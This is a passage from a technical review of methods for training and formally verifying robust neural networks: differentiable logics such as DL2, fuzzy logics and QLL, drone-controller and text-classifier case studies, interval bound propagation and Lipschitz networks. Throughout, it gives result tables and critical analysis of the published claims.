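| Fuzzy logic | 0.3 | 157 / 301 | 52.16% | 31.4–71.2% |
| Fuzzy logic | 0.4 | 27 / 293 | 9.22% | 5.4–46.8% |

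The poster includes no explanation for why fewer than 500 images are counted. The uncounted images can't be the misclassified ones, because the number of misclassified images wouldn't change with ε. Most likely, the verifier ran out of time on them. The last column therefore gives the range of possible results, from the property failing around every uncounted image to it holding around all of them. The ranges for DL2 and fuzzy logic overlap at every ε, so DL2's apparent advantage at ε = 0.4 isn't established.

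There is a gap between attack and proof however the results are interpreted. For DL2 at ε = 0.4, the verifier did not prove the constraint for 283 of the 356 counted images. If it found a violation for each of those 283, the attack missed violations around more than half of the 500 images. The much better results at ε = 0.2 suggest that training on a larger ball than the one that needs a proof could narrow the gap.

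The table probably doesn't concern SR, although the poster defines SR for its training experiment. The network trained without constraints had a CSec of 79.68%, compared with 0.02% for SR at the same ε in the journal article. The article also includes a verification experiment, which is probably the published version of the one in the table.

Another poster, *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics*, by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, describes networks that identify the visible faces of a die in a photograph. The constraint forbids predicting two opposite faces at once. DL2 training raised CSec from 8.7% to 37.7%, but the verifier proved the constraint around none of the 49 images it counted. With a new smooth logic, apparently a forerunner of QLL, it proved the constraint around all 66 images it counted. The test set had 69 images, so here too the verification results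 leave some out. In slides on a later version of the experiment, Flinkow (2026) kept every image in the total and marked those that timed out as unknown. At the largest ε, the verifier proved the constraint around 91.2% of images with the new logic, with five images unknown, compared with 1.5% for DL2.

### Training on classification robustness itself

The QLL paper tests most directly whether networks can learn CR. It writes CR as comparisons between raw scores, trains networks on that formula with seven logics, and uses Marabou to try to prove the same formula.

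The classifiers for MNIST and Fashion MNIST are small, each with two convolutional layers, of 4 and 8 filters, followed by two ordinary layers. Training ran for 100 passes, with five random starts for each logic. The search for violations took 20 steps from each of two starting points. The time limit for Marabou was 30 seconds per image, on a fixed random sample of the test set.

The table shows results for CR on MNIST at ε = 0.2, as the mean and standard deviation over the runs. Each network undergoes two attacks, one with a loss from the logic used in training and one with a QLL loss.

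| Training | Accuracy | CSec, own logic | CSec, QLL attack | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 97.6 ± 0.4% | – | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.0 ± 0.0% |
| DL2 | 97.1 ± 1.2% | 70.4 ± 34.0% | 23.1 ± 20.3% | 10.4 ± 21.6% | 26.4 ± 32.8% |
| Gödel | 97.5 ± 0.4% | 94.7 ± 1.6% | 0.3 ± 0.3% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.4 ± 0.5% |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6 ± 0.3% | 92.3 ± 5.1% | 0.2 ± 0.1% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.2 ± 0.4% |
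| Product | 97.6 ± 0.4% | 94.3 ± 3.0% | 0.3 ± 0.2% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.5 ± 0.6% |
| Yager | 97.5 ± 0.6% | 93.3 ± 2.7% | 0.2 ± 0.3% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.2 ± 0.5% |
| STL | 97.7 ± 0.5% | 68.5 ± 34.9% | 8.2 ± 3.4% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 4.0 ± 6.2% |
| QLL | 96.1 ± 0.8% | 67.7 ± 4.0% | 67.8 ± 4.0% | 46.0 ± 23.2% | 30.0 ± 28.8% |

With QLL training, CR held for about 46% of the images on average, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. At half the radius, ε = 0.1, CR held for 88.2%. On Fashion MNIST at ε = 0.2, the paper reports 23.2 ± 9.6% for QLL and 0% for the others. These results show that a network can learn CR from a loss that encodes it.

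The networks trained with fuzzy logics are about as fragile as the one trained without constraints, although they look best if each network is tested only with its own attack. The network trained with Gödel's logic has a CSec of 94.7% under its own attack but 0.3% under the QLL attack. A fuzzy loss, like DL2's, is flat wherever the constraint holds, so the search stops near its starting point. Because the search fails in the same way during training, it never supplies the inputs that would make the network more robust.

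The gap between attack and proof therefore has two causes. For DL2, most of the gap comes from a weak attack, since changing the attack alone lowers CSec from 70.4% to 23.1%. For QLL, both attacks give almost the same CSec, and much of the remaining gap consists of images that Marabou couldn't decide in 30 seconds.

### Separating the logic from the search

The QLL paper uses each logic both to find the bad input and to correct the network, so QLL's advantage could come from either use. Training networks with DL2 on inputs found by a QLL search would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include this test.

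Its results for SCR give a partial answer. SCR is a single comparison, so it doesn't use the rules for "and" and "or". STL and QLL both use the plain difference between the threshold and the score, and they gave identical results: SCR was proved for 93.4% of MNIST images at ε = 0.1. With DL2, which cuts the difference off at zero, it was proved for 24.2%. On Fashion MNIST at ε = 0.2, the figures were 99.0% and 15.2%. The cut-off alone can therefore greatly change the share of images for which SCR is proved.

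However, this doesn't show that the networks' decisions were robust, because a network can meet a threshold on raw scores by raising all ten together. Without the cut-off, raising them further keeps lowering the loss, however high they already are. The paper doesn't report whether its networks did this. CR compares scores with each other, so raising them all together doesn't help satisfy it.

The paper also credits shadow-lifting for the results, but its figures make this doubtful. The product logic and STL are both shadow-lifting under the weaker definition, and neither produced any proofs of CR at ε = 0.2. The paper acknowledges that its experiments don't separate the effect of shadow-lifting from that of the range of values a logic uses.

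A third constraint, on Fashion MNIST, concerns groups of classes. An image of clothing must score higher for its true class than for any type of footwear, and an image of footwear must score higher for its true class than for any type of clothing. For this constraint, the paper varied QLL's hardness parameter p, which controls how closely QLL's "and" follows the maximum.

| Training | Accuracy | Proved, ε = 0.1 |
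|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 87.4% | 19.0 ± 0.0% |
| DL2 | 86.9% | 31.0 ± 19.0% |
| STL, best setting | 87.0% | 28.4 ± 16.0% |
| QLL, p = 1 | 84.4% | 97.4 ± 2.5% |
| QLL, p = 2 | 84.9% | 90.4 ± 12.6% |
| QLL, p = 5 | 85.2% | 87.2 ± 12.3% |
| QLL, p = 10 | 85.3% | 88.0 ± 11.4% |

The softest version had the highest average, although the spreads overlap. This doesn't support the idea that approximating the maximum more closely makes training more effective. Spreading the gradient over several rival classes may matter more.

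QLL's lead is much smaller on the dice. For the rule against predicting two opposite faces, at ε = 4/255, the best QLL setting reached 82.9 ± 7.2% and the best STL setting 82.4 ± 18.9%. For the stricter rule that the network must predict exactly one face of each opposite pair, QLL reached 14.7 ± 10.3% and STL 10.6 ± 9.1%. Networks trained with DL2 and the fuzzy logics had a CSec of 86% to 92% on this stricter rule under their own attacks, but fewer proofs than the network trained without constraints. The paper's claim that QLL does substantially better than every other logic on every constraint is too strong, since QLL ties with STL on SCR and is barely ahead on the dice.

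### How far the comparison can be trusted

CR varied widely between runs. DL2's five percentages have a mean of 10.4 and a standard deviation of 21.6, which is possible only if one is about 49 and the other four add up to about 3. One DL2 network therefore did slightly better than the average QLL network, and the other four failed almost completely. DL2's loss can lead to a provably robust network, but rarely did here.

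The QLL and DL2 averages differ by 35.6 points. If the runs are independent, the standard error of this difference is about 14 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain. The undecided images add to the uncertainty. If CR held around all of them, the averages would be 76% for QLL and 37% for DL2. The true QLL average can't be that high, because the attack found violations for about 32% of test images.

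A more important gap is that the experiment didn't include a comparison with ordinary adversarial training. The baseline was trained without attacked inputs. For CR, the QLL loss is a form of cross-entropy at the input that the search finds. With the p = 5 used here, every raw score is multiplied by 5 before the cross-entropy is computed, and the result is divided by 5. The successful method is therefore very close to adversarial training with an extra loss term for clean images, which Casadio and colleagues used as a control. A network trained that way might have yielded as many proofs. The results show that CR can be learned, but not that learning it requires a logic.

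The comparison that QLL won comes from the paper that proposed QLL. The paper used one learning rate and one weighting rule for every logic, which avoids favoring QLL through tuning, but those settings may still suit some logics better than others. The code is published, and Flinkow lists the paper among preprints in submission or preparation.

The paper describes its experiments as purely demonstrative. The dice data set has 272 training images and 68 test images, so one test image changes a result by about 1.5 percentage points. Even though the networks are small, verification took almost nine days of computing time, compared with less than four for training.

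## Case studies in control and language

In an image benchmark, a robustness rule covers a small ball around each picture. In a real application, engineers have to choose which inputs the rule covers and write it in a form that training and verification tools accept. Case studies on a gliding drone and on text classifiers tested whether this is possible. The studies are weaker evidence about which method works best, because each uses only one or two data sets and a few small networks.

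### Four rules for a gliding drone

In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) simulated a drone seven centimeters long, modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. It steers by shifting its center of mass. Every half second, a neural network uses six numbers to choose the shift: two velocities, the pitch angle, its rate of change, and the horizontal and vertical positions x and y. The network's one output normally lies between 0.181 and 0.193, and higher values pitch the drone down. The drone should follow the line y = −x, descending one meter for every meter it moves forward. The network learned by imitating a conventional controller in nine simulated flights.

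Flinkow and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units, on one of four rules at a time:

1. If the drone is at least 2 m above the path, the output must be at least 0.187, which pitches it down.
2. If the drone is within 2 m of the path at a moderate pitch angle, the output must lie between 0.184 and 0.19.
3. If the drone is up to 2 m above the path, moving fast and pitching down quickly, the output must be at most 0.187, which pitches it up.
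4. If the drone is within 2 m of the path, the output may differ from the output at a data point by at most 0.3 times the distance between the two inputs. This is LR with L = 0.3, but over a large region instead of an ε-ball.

Each cell in the table gives the prediction error in thousandths, followed by CSec. The error is the root mean squared error, which measures the typical gap between the network's output and the target.

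| Rule | No constraint | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Far above the path | 0.36 / 34.38% | 0.66 / 98.44% | 0.69 / 98.44% |
| 2. Near the path | 0.36 / 0% | 1.04 / 95.31% | 1.08–1.12 / 82.81–85.94% |
| 3. Fast and pitching down | 0.36 / 0% | 1.23 / 95.31% | 1.16 / 92.19% |
| 4. Lipschitz, L = 0.3 | 0.36 / 0% | 1.85 / 71.88% | 2.17 / 93.75% |

Training greatly increased CSec for every rule but also increased the error. For the Lipschitz rule, the error rose about fivefold with DL2 and sixfold with fuzzy logic. If these errors are in the output's units, they equal 15% and 18% of its normal range, compared with 3% without the constraint. The error matters because a controller that always outputs 0.187 satisfies all four rules without ever steering.

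The third rule provides the best argument for training with constraints. Kessler and colleagues describe it as desirable behavior that the training data do not contain, so a network can't learn it by imitation. The ordinary network broke the rule at every random input and under every attack.

The meaning of L = 0.3 for this drone is unclear, because L depends on the scale and training probably used rescaled numbers. In raw units, an output that stays within its range of 0.012 could break the rule only at inputs less than 0.04 from the data point. But the ordinary network broke it at 42% of random inputs, most of which would be much further away.

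Fuzzy logic's higher CSec for the Lipschitz rule may come from its loss for "at most", which, unlike DL2's, doesn't shrink near the data point. If the output changes at twice the permitted rate, the fuzzy loss is ⅓ at every distance from the point. However, the fuzzy network also had a larger error than the DL2 network.

The other differences between the logics are small. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests 64 test points, so a single point changes a result by 1.6 percentage points. At least one part of the second rule always holds and has a truth value of 1, because an output can't be both below 0.184 and above 0.19. All four fuzzy versions of "and" then return the truth value of the other part, so they define the same loss. Yet three of them scored 82.81% and Yager's logic scored 85.94%, a difference of two test points that must come from numerical details or chance rather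 than the logic.

### Fitting the rules to the tools

The drone is at least 2 m above the path if y ≥ 2 − x. This condition relates two inputs, but the training framework accepts only constant bounds, so Flinkow and colleagues replaced the drone's x with the constant x of a data point. In their published definition, the drone's own x can still take any permitted value.

Suppose the data point has x = 10, so the rule covers every input with y ≥ −8. A drone at x = 1 and y = −5 is 4 m below the path, but the simplified rule requires it to pitch down, away from the path. A drone at x = 30 and y = −20 is 10 m above the path, but this data point's box doesn't include it. Fixing x at 10 as well would have excluded the cases where the rule is wrong, but the boxes would then cover only horizontal positions that occur in the data.

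The published condition for "moving fast" in the third rule also contains an apparent misprint. It requires the local x-velocity to be at most −0.3, but this velocity ranges from 0.97 to 3.49, so no permitted input can satisfy it. Kessler and colleagues apply the same limit to the other velocity, which ranges from −0.61 to −0.04.

An earlier simplification removed more. Kessler and colleagues wanted to prove that, from any starting state, the drone eventually comes within a given distance of the path and stays there. The proof requires a tool that handles both the equations of flight and unlimited time. Marabou can't handle the equations, and CORA, which calculates the states a moving system can reach, can't handle unlimited time.

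They split the goal into rules about the controller's output at a single moment, which Marabou could check, and rules about a 20-second flight, which CORA could check. The rules for a single moment don't guarantee that the drone follows the path, since the controller that never steers also satisfies them.

### What the verifiers proved about the drone

Marabou accepts linear relations between inputs, so Kessler and colleagues could verify the first rule in its original form. The smallest height above the path from which they found that the rule provably holds was 46 m for the ordinary network, 30 m for both the adversarially trained network and the one trained with DL2, and 27 m for the one trained with Gödel's logic. Training with the logics had used a height of 2 m.

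Under the input ranges that Flinkow and colleagues give, the drone can be at most 45.9 m above the path, so the proof for the ordinary network covers no inputs. A mirror-image rule, which tells a drone far below the path to pitch up, held from 42 m for all four networks. The drone can be at most 41.2 m below the path, so these proofs cover no inputs either. Kessler and colleagues acknowledge that such wide margins make the guarantees useless in practice.

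These results look much worse than the first rule's CSec of 98.44%, partly because a rule about a whole region is false if even one of 64 attacks finds a violation inside the original region.

The second rule failed at every distance for the ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and the study reports no result for the logic-trained ones. The third rule held at every distance for every network tested, including the ordinary one. This is hard to reconcile with the training results, in which an ordinary network broke the rule at every random input. The two studies describe networks of different sizes, and the boxes used in training don't match the original regions.

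The Lipschitz rule (LR) was the hardest to verify because it compares two outputs of the same network. Kessler and colleagues put two copies of the network into one file, but they couldn't include the distance between the inputs in the formula, so they replaced the limit L‖x − x̂‖ with the constant L/ε. LR implies a limit of Lε, so for ε = 0.001 the constant is a million times too large. A network that breaks this looser rule also breaks LR, but proving that a network obeys the looser rule gives almost no evidence that it obeys LR.

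At ε = 0.001 and L = 0.00001, Marabou proved that the looser rule holds in the regions surrounding 17.0% of training points for the ordinary network and 23.9% for the adversarially trained one. The adversarial training used PGD to search for the steepest rate of change and added the result to the prediction loss. The study reports no such proofs for networks trained with DL2 or fuzzy logic, so the large gains in CSec for the Lipschitz rule remain unverified.

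The simulated flight gave a more useful guarantee. CORA proved that the adversarially trained network brings the drone within 2 m of the path after 20 seconds, but it could not prove this for the ordinary network. CORA overestimates the set of reachable positions, so its failure doesn't show that the ordinary network would fail to get that close. The proof covers only a small set of starting states, with heights from 1.43 to 4.29 m and fixed values for the other five inputs. Larger sets caused the calculation to fail, and some runs took more than eight hours.

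### Regions around sentences

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied two text classifiers that could act as safety filters for a chatbot. One recognises questions such as "Are you a robot?", which the chatbot must answer honestly. The other recognises medical questions, so that the chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. A separate network, called an embedding model, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. In the main experiments, the classifier takes 30 of these numbers as input. The proofs cover the classifier but not the embedding model.

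Most points near a sentence's vector don't correspond to any sentence, whereas every point near an image is also an image. Changing one word or letter can shift all 30 numbers in the vector at once. An altered sentence lies inside the original's ε-cube only if each of its numbers is within ε of the corresponding number in the original. If each number independently had an 80% chance of meeting this condition, only about 0.1% of altered sentences would fall inside the cube.

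A larger ε includes more sentences but makes the property harder to prove. Casadio and colleagues therefore built regions from altered sentences. For the robot questions, they repeated, deleted or reordered words, or changed verbs, as in changing "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" to "Can u tell me if you were a chatbot?" For the medical questions, they used Polyjuice, a language model that generates variations of a sentence. They then rotated the coordinates to make the boxes tighter and drew the smallest box around the vectors of the original sentence and its variations.

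The next table compares these boxes with cubes, using an ordinary classifier and the verifier ERAN. Each cell gives the share of regions where ERAN proved the classifier correct throughout, then the share of newly generated sentences that fall inside at least one region.

| Region | Robot questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% / 1.95% | 97.86% / 0.09% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | 0% / 38.47% | 5.00% / 28.49% |
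| Box around altered sentences | 1.80% / 47.67% | 50.09% / 28.74% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but almost useless; for the medical questions, they contain only 10 of 11,209 new sentences. The boxes contain at least as many new sentences as the larger cubes and are easier to verify, even though the average medical box has about 200 times the volume of the larger cube.

The second figure in each cell overstates the benefit because it also counts sentences in regions that ERAN could not verify. The new sentences also came from the same kinds of alterations that produced the boxes, so sentences from real users may fall inside them less often.

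### Training on the sentence regions

Casadio and colleagues then trained classifiers on the worst point PGD found in each region. PGD used a different step size in each dimension because the boxes are much wider in some directions than in others. The loss was cross-entropy, with no differentiable logic, so this is adversarial training for CR in a new type of region. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test sentences, then the share of boxes that Marabou verified. The boxes come from word alterations for the robot questions and from Polyjuice for the medical ones.

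| Training | Robot questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.57% / 11.69% | 94.49% / 61.57% |
| Augmentation with spelling errors | 93.20% / 13.90% | 93.46% / 49.65% |
| Augmentation with word changes or Polyjuice | 94.59% / 11.30% | 93.19% / 38.22% |
| Adversarial, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 92.24% / 41.93% | 95.04% / 66.22% |
| Adversarial, spelling-error boxes | 92.51% / 41.93% | 95.09% / 76.58% |
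| Adversarial, the boxes being verified | 92.37% / 45.12% | 93.49% / 82.24% |

Adversarial training raised the verified share substantially and changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points. For the robot questions, training on cubes did almost as well as training on regions built from sentences. The type of region mattered more for the medical questions, but part of that difference may be due to size, because the cubes were much smaller than the boxes used in the test.

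Data augmentation helped much less. With Marabou, augmentation with spelling errors raised the verified share for the robot questions on every type of region built from altered sentences, for example from 4.88% to 8.49% on spelling-error boxes. These results are exceptions to Casadio and colleagues' conclusion that data augmentation reduces the verified share.

The choice of verifier can change which training method looks best. ERAN verified 59.76% of the medical boxes after training on cubes and 57.36% after training on the boxes themselves, while Marabou verified more after training on the boxes. For the box-trained network, α,β-CROWN verified 88.41% and Marabou 82.24%, probably because Marabou ran out of time on some boxes.

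### When a paraphrase changes the answer

A box built from altered sentences is a valid specification only if the alterations keep the original class. Paraphrasing often changes it. In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna, an open chatbot model, to rephrase sentences. It turned "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If a verifier proved that the classifier treats both as robot questions, it would be proving that the classifier mislabels the second.

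Two people checked a sample of the alterations. For Vicuna's versions of the robot sentences, they judged the label wrong in 20% and 24% of cases. Their agreement on individual labels was poor, so these rates are rough. Casadio and colleagues also tried removing paraphrases whose vectors differed too much in direction from the original's. This filter can miss changes in meaning that the embedding model doesn't capture.

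The robot-question classifier trained on the new boxes recognised 94.66% of altered questions, compared with 71.86% for the ordinary classifier. But it also raised more false alarms on ordinary sentences. The share of flagged sentences that really were robot questions fell from 95.68% to 84.97%, and with the largest embedding model it fell from 96.74% to 60.18%.

One likely reason is that the experiments built boxes only around sentences that the filter should flag. A classifier that flags everything satisfies the property in every such box. On a data set with equal numbers of both classes, half of its flags would be correct, which is not far below 60.18%. Filtering the paraphrases raised that figure only to 63.05%.

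## Training methods that guarantee the constraint

Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss over the whole ball, rather than the loss at the input PGD finds, which is only a lower bound. Lipschitz networks limit how fast the scores can change anywhere, and constraint layers alter the outputs so that they always satisfy a rule. These methods differ in which definitions of robustness they can guarantee and in their drawbacks.

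### Interval bounds on a small network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in a network with a range that is certain to contain it. Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 0.1)

The true class y has score h₁, and the only other class, j, has score h₂. At x̂ = (0.6, 0.4), the scores are 1.0 and 0.1, so y's score is 0.9 higher. For ε = 0.1, IBP works as follows.

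1. The inputs lie between 0.5 and 0.7 for x₁ and between 0.3 and 0.5 for x₂.
2. Each unit first computes a weighted sum. The middle of its range is its value at x̂, and the radius is the sum of the input radii multiplied by the absolute values of the weights. Here both radii are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the sums lie between 0.8 and 1.2 and between −0.1 and 0.3.
3. ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so it is enough to apply it to both ends of each range. This gives 0.8 to 1.2 for h₁ and 0 to 0.3 for h₂.
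4. The lowest possible score of y minus the highest possible score of j is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

The result is positive, so the score for y is higher than the score for j at every input in the ball. With more classes, repeating the subtraction for each class other than y gives the pairwise form of CR. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes how training then computes cross-entropy from these worst-case differences. In the example, this loss is log(1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.47, while the exact worst-case loss is 0.40 and the loss at x̂ is 0.34.

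If the IBP loss at an image is below log 2 (about 0.69), the network is guaranteed to satisfy CR around that image. A small average IBP loss therefore limits the robust error, even if the true worst-case inputs are unknown.

IBP can also establish SCR and SR. A loss of 0.47 means the true class has a probability of at least e^(−0.47) ≈ 0.62 throughout the ball, which satisfies SCR with η = 0.52. Neither score can move more than 0.2 from its value at x̂, so SR holds for raw scores with δ = 0.2. The ranges don't prove LR, because the change LR permits shrinks to zero as the input approaches x̂, while the ranges are fixed for the whole ball. Proving LR requires a bound on the slope.

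### How much the bounds overestimate

The true smallest lead in the example is 0.7, but IBP gives a bound of 0.5 because it combines the lowest h₁, at (0.5, 0.3), with the highest h₂, at (0.7, 0.3). No single input produces both. At ε = 0.25 the IBP bound is −0.1, which doesn't prove that the lead stays positive, even though the lead never falls below 0.4.

Linear relaxations are tighter because they keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. The second unit can be on or off inside the ball. Over the range from −0.1 to 0.3, the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of ReLU is a triangle, and its upper edge gives h₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂). The lead is then at least

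x₁ + x₂ − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ ≥ 0.65

No convex shape for this unit alone can give a better bound, and this one is still below 0.7. A complete verifier proves the bound of 0.7 by considering two cases. If the second unit is on, the lead is 2x₂ + 0.1, which is at least 0.7. If it is off, the lead is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9 under that condition. Current verifiers use this method, called branch and bound.

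Depth makes IBP's overestimate worse. Consider a layer that turns (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). Applying it twice returns the original pair, but IBP multiplies the radius by √2 with each application. After 20 such layers the output equals the input, but the IBP box is 1,024 times too wide in each direction. A linear relaxation would give the exact bounds because this network is linear.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse

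Training on IBP, the loosest common bound, has given the best results, although a tighter bound would be expected to give a better network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to IBP's relative smoothness and continuity. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma cite a finding by Jovanović and others that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. Some linear relaxations use whichever of two lower edges encloses the smaller area for each ReLU unit. A tiny change in the weights can switch the edge and make the bound jump, whereas the IBP bound changes continuously.

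Training also changes how loose the bound is. Melis and colleagues cite a finding by Mao and others that IBP training produces networks whose boxes fit their true outputs more closely, while training with other bounds does not. For instance, IBP is exact for each score if no weight is negative, so training can reduce the overestimate by moving the weights towards patterns that cancel less. Restricting the weights this way excludes many accurate networks, which helps explain why training with IBP alone lowers clean accuracy so much.

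IBP also applies more generally than convex relaxations, according to *Position* (2025), although until very recently both could handle only a limited range of network architectures.

### Mixing the bound with an attack

Newer methods reduce the loss of accuracy by giving the bound less influence. MTL-IBP minimises

(1 − α) · (loss at PGD's input) + α · (IBP loss)

and SABR computes the IBP loss only for a small box around an input that an attack has found. De Palma's CC-DIST also trains the network to match the internal features of an adversarially trained teacher. AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, replaces the label in the attack term with the teacher's probabilities on the clean image. In their test on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, α ranged from only 0.0005 to 0.05. Lowering it raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy,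 the share of test images for which a verifier proves CR, rose at first and then collapsed.

These mixed losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust. The guarantee comes from running a verifier on the trained network, one image at a time. Training with the IBP term produces a network on which the verifier can succeed.

On MNIST with ε = 0.3, AD-CERT's teacher network classified 93.83% of test images correctly under a strong combination of attacks, but the verifier proved CR for none of the first ten images it tried, with 1,000 seconds for each. The AD-CERT network, which had the same architecture, had 94.64% accuracy under attack and 93.98% certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the AD-CERT network's certified accuracy was 35.84%, less than a percentage point below its accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy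 was 53.69%, compared with the teacher's 73.55%.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that published comparisons depend too much on tuning. Each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, but most papers report only one point on that trade-off curve. They gave every method the same budget of 300 training runs per benchmark and compared the whole curves. Each row marked "retuned" shows one point from their curves, and the other rows show figures that Melis and colleagues report or cite. Distance is the largest change in any pixel.

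| Data and ε | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP, retuned | 98.52% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR, retuned | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
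| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP, retuned | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CC-DIST | 43.78% | 27.88% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75% | 30.67% |

Melis and colleagues claim that AD-CERT has the best certified accuracy among ReLU networks in all five settings. The claim doesn't hold on Tiny ImageNet, where the retuned MTL-IBP beats AD-CERT by about 2.5 points. Kaulen and colleagues count only differences above 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw across three training seeds. Several other differences are too small to count by that standard, and plain IBP, the oldest method in the table, ties with AD-CERT on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

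Tuning also affects direct comparisons. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-DIST themselves, it reached 59.80% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, 5.4 points below AD-CERT in the same test. De Palma reported 64.60% for CC-DIST, which removes most of that gap.

All these numbers are probably somewhat optimistic, because researchers in this field often choose their settings on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with a separate validation set and got worse results in almost every case.

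The MNIST figures are far above the 46% that the best penalty-trained networks in the QLL experiments reached for CR, even at the smaller ε of 0.2. This is partly because the QLL networks were much smaller than AD-CERT's seven-layer network and their verifier had only 30 seconds per image.

### Bounding the Lipschitz constant layer by layer

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review ten years of networks that control L by design. Most of this work uses Euclidean distance for both inputs and scores. L is at most the product of the layers' stretch factors, and ReLU's factor is 1. Two outputs of a layer that computes Wx + b differ by W(x − x′), so the layer's factor is ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector, called its spectral norm. A network with K weight layers therefore satisfies

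L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖

In the two-unit example, the first layer stretches every vector by √2. The scores are the outputs of the two units, which contributes a factor of 1, so L is at most √2.

The bound on L turns the lead of the predicted class into a certified radius. Let class y lead every rival by at least M at x̂, and move the input by a vector d. If the scores of y and a rival j change by u and v, their difference changes by at most

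|u − v| ≤ √2 · √(u² + v²) ≤ √2 · L · ‖d‖

The first inequality holds because (u − v)² is never more than 2(u² + v²), and the second is the Lipschitz bound. The predicted class therefore can't change as long as

‖d‖ < M / (√2 · L)

In the example, this radius is 0.9/(√2 · √2) = 0.45. The certificate is exact because both scores equal 0.55 at (0.6, −0.05), which is 0.45 from x̂. If both distances are measured as the largest change in any coordinate, the radius becomes M/(2L), which gives the rule requiring a lead of more than 2Lε.

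This method enforces a global form of LR, because the same L applies to every pair of inputs. It therefore also guarantees SR, and it guarantees CR wherever the correct class's score is far enough above the others. Brau and colleagues stress that the certificate alone doesn't show that the prediction is right.

### Training for a large lead

In an ordinary network, the product of the layers' factors is usually far too large to be useful. With ten layers that each stretch by up to 3, the bound is already 59,049. Lipschitz networks therefore keep each factor at or below 1, in one of three ways:

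- A penalty pushes each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves all lengths. The result is only approximately orthogonal, so the limit of 1 isn't guaranteed.
- A formula converts unrestricted parameters into a matrix that stretches nothing. Dividing a matrix by its spectral norm is the simplest example.
- The optimiser starts from orthogonal matrices and takes only steps that keep them orthogonal.

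Limiting L is not enough, because a constant network has an L of zero and no lead. Training also needs a loss that rewards large leads, such as

max(0, √2 · L · ε − M)

where M is now the true class's lead over its strongest rival. This is the pairwise CR loss with a margin of √2Lε, evaluated only at the clean image. If it is zero, the true class keeps its lead everywhere closer than ε, so training needs no search of the ball. Leino and colleagues' classifier with an output for "no prediction" uses the same quantity, giving that output the strongest rival's score plus √2Lε.

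In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary 56-layer network had a lead of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image, but the lead vanished within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. A large lead is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless L is known.

### What Lipschitz networks cost

A Lipschitz network computes its certificate in the same forward pass as its prediction. Verifying a network after certified training takes much longer. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying the MTL-IBP networks and 1,585 hours verifying the SABR networks. Cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced these times to 208 and 227 hours without changing which networks performed best.

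Much of the computation moves to training, where most Lipschitz methods must convert every layer's parameters at every step. Some methods can store the converted matrices after training. Others must compute a Fourier transform and its inverse in each convolutional layer, or a truncated series, every time the network runs.

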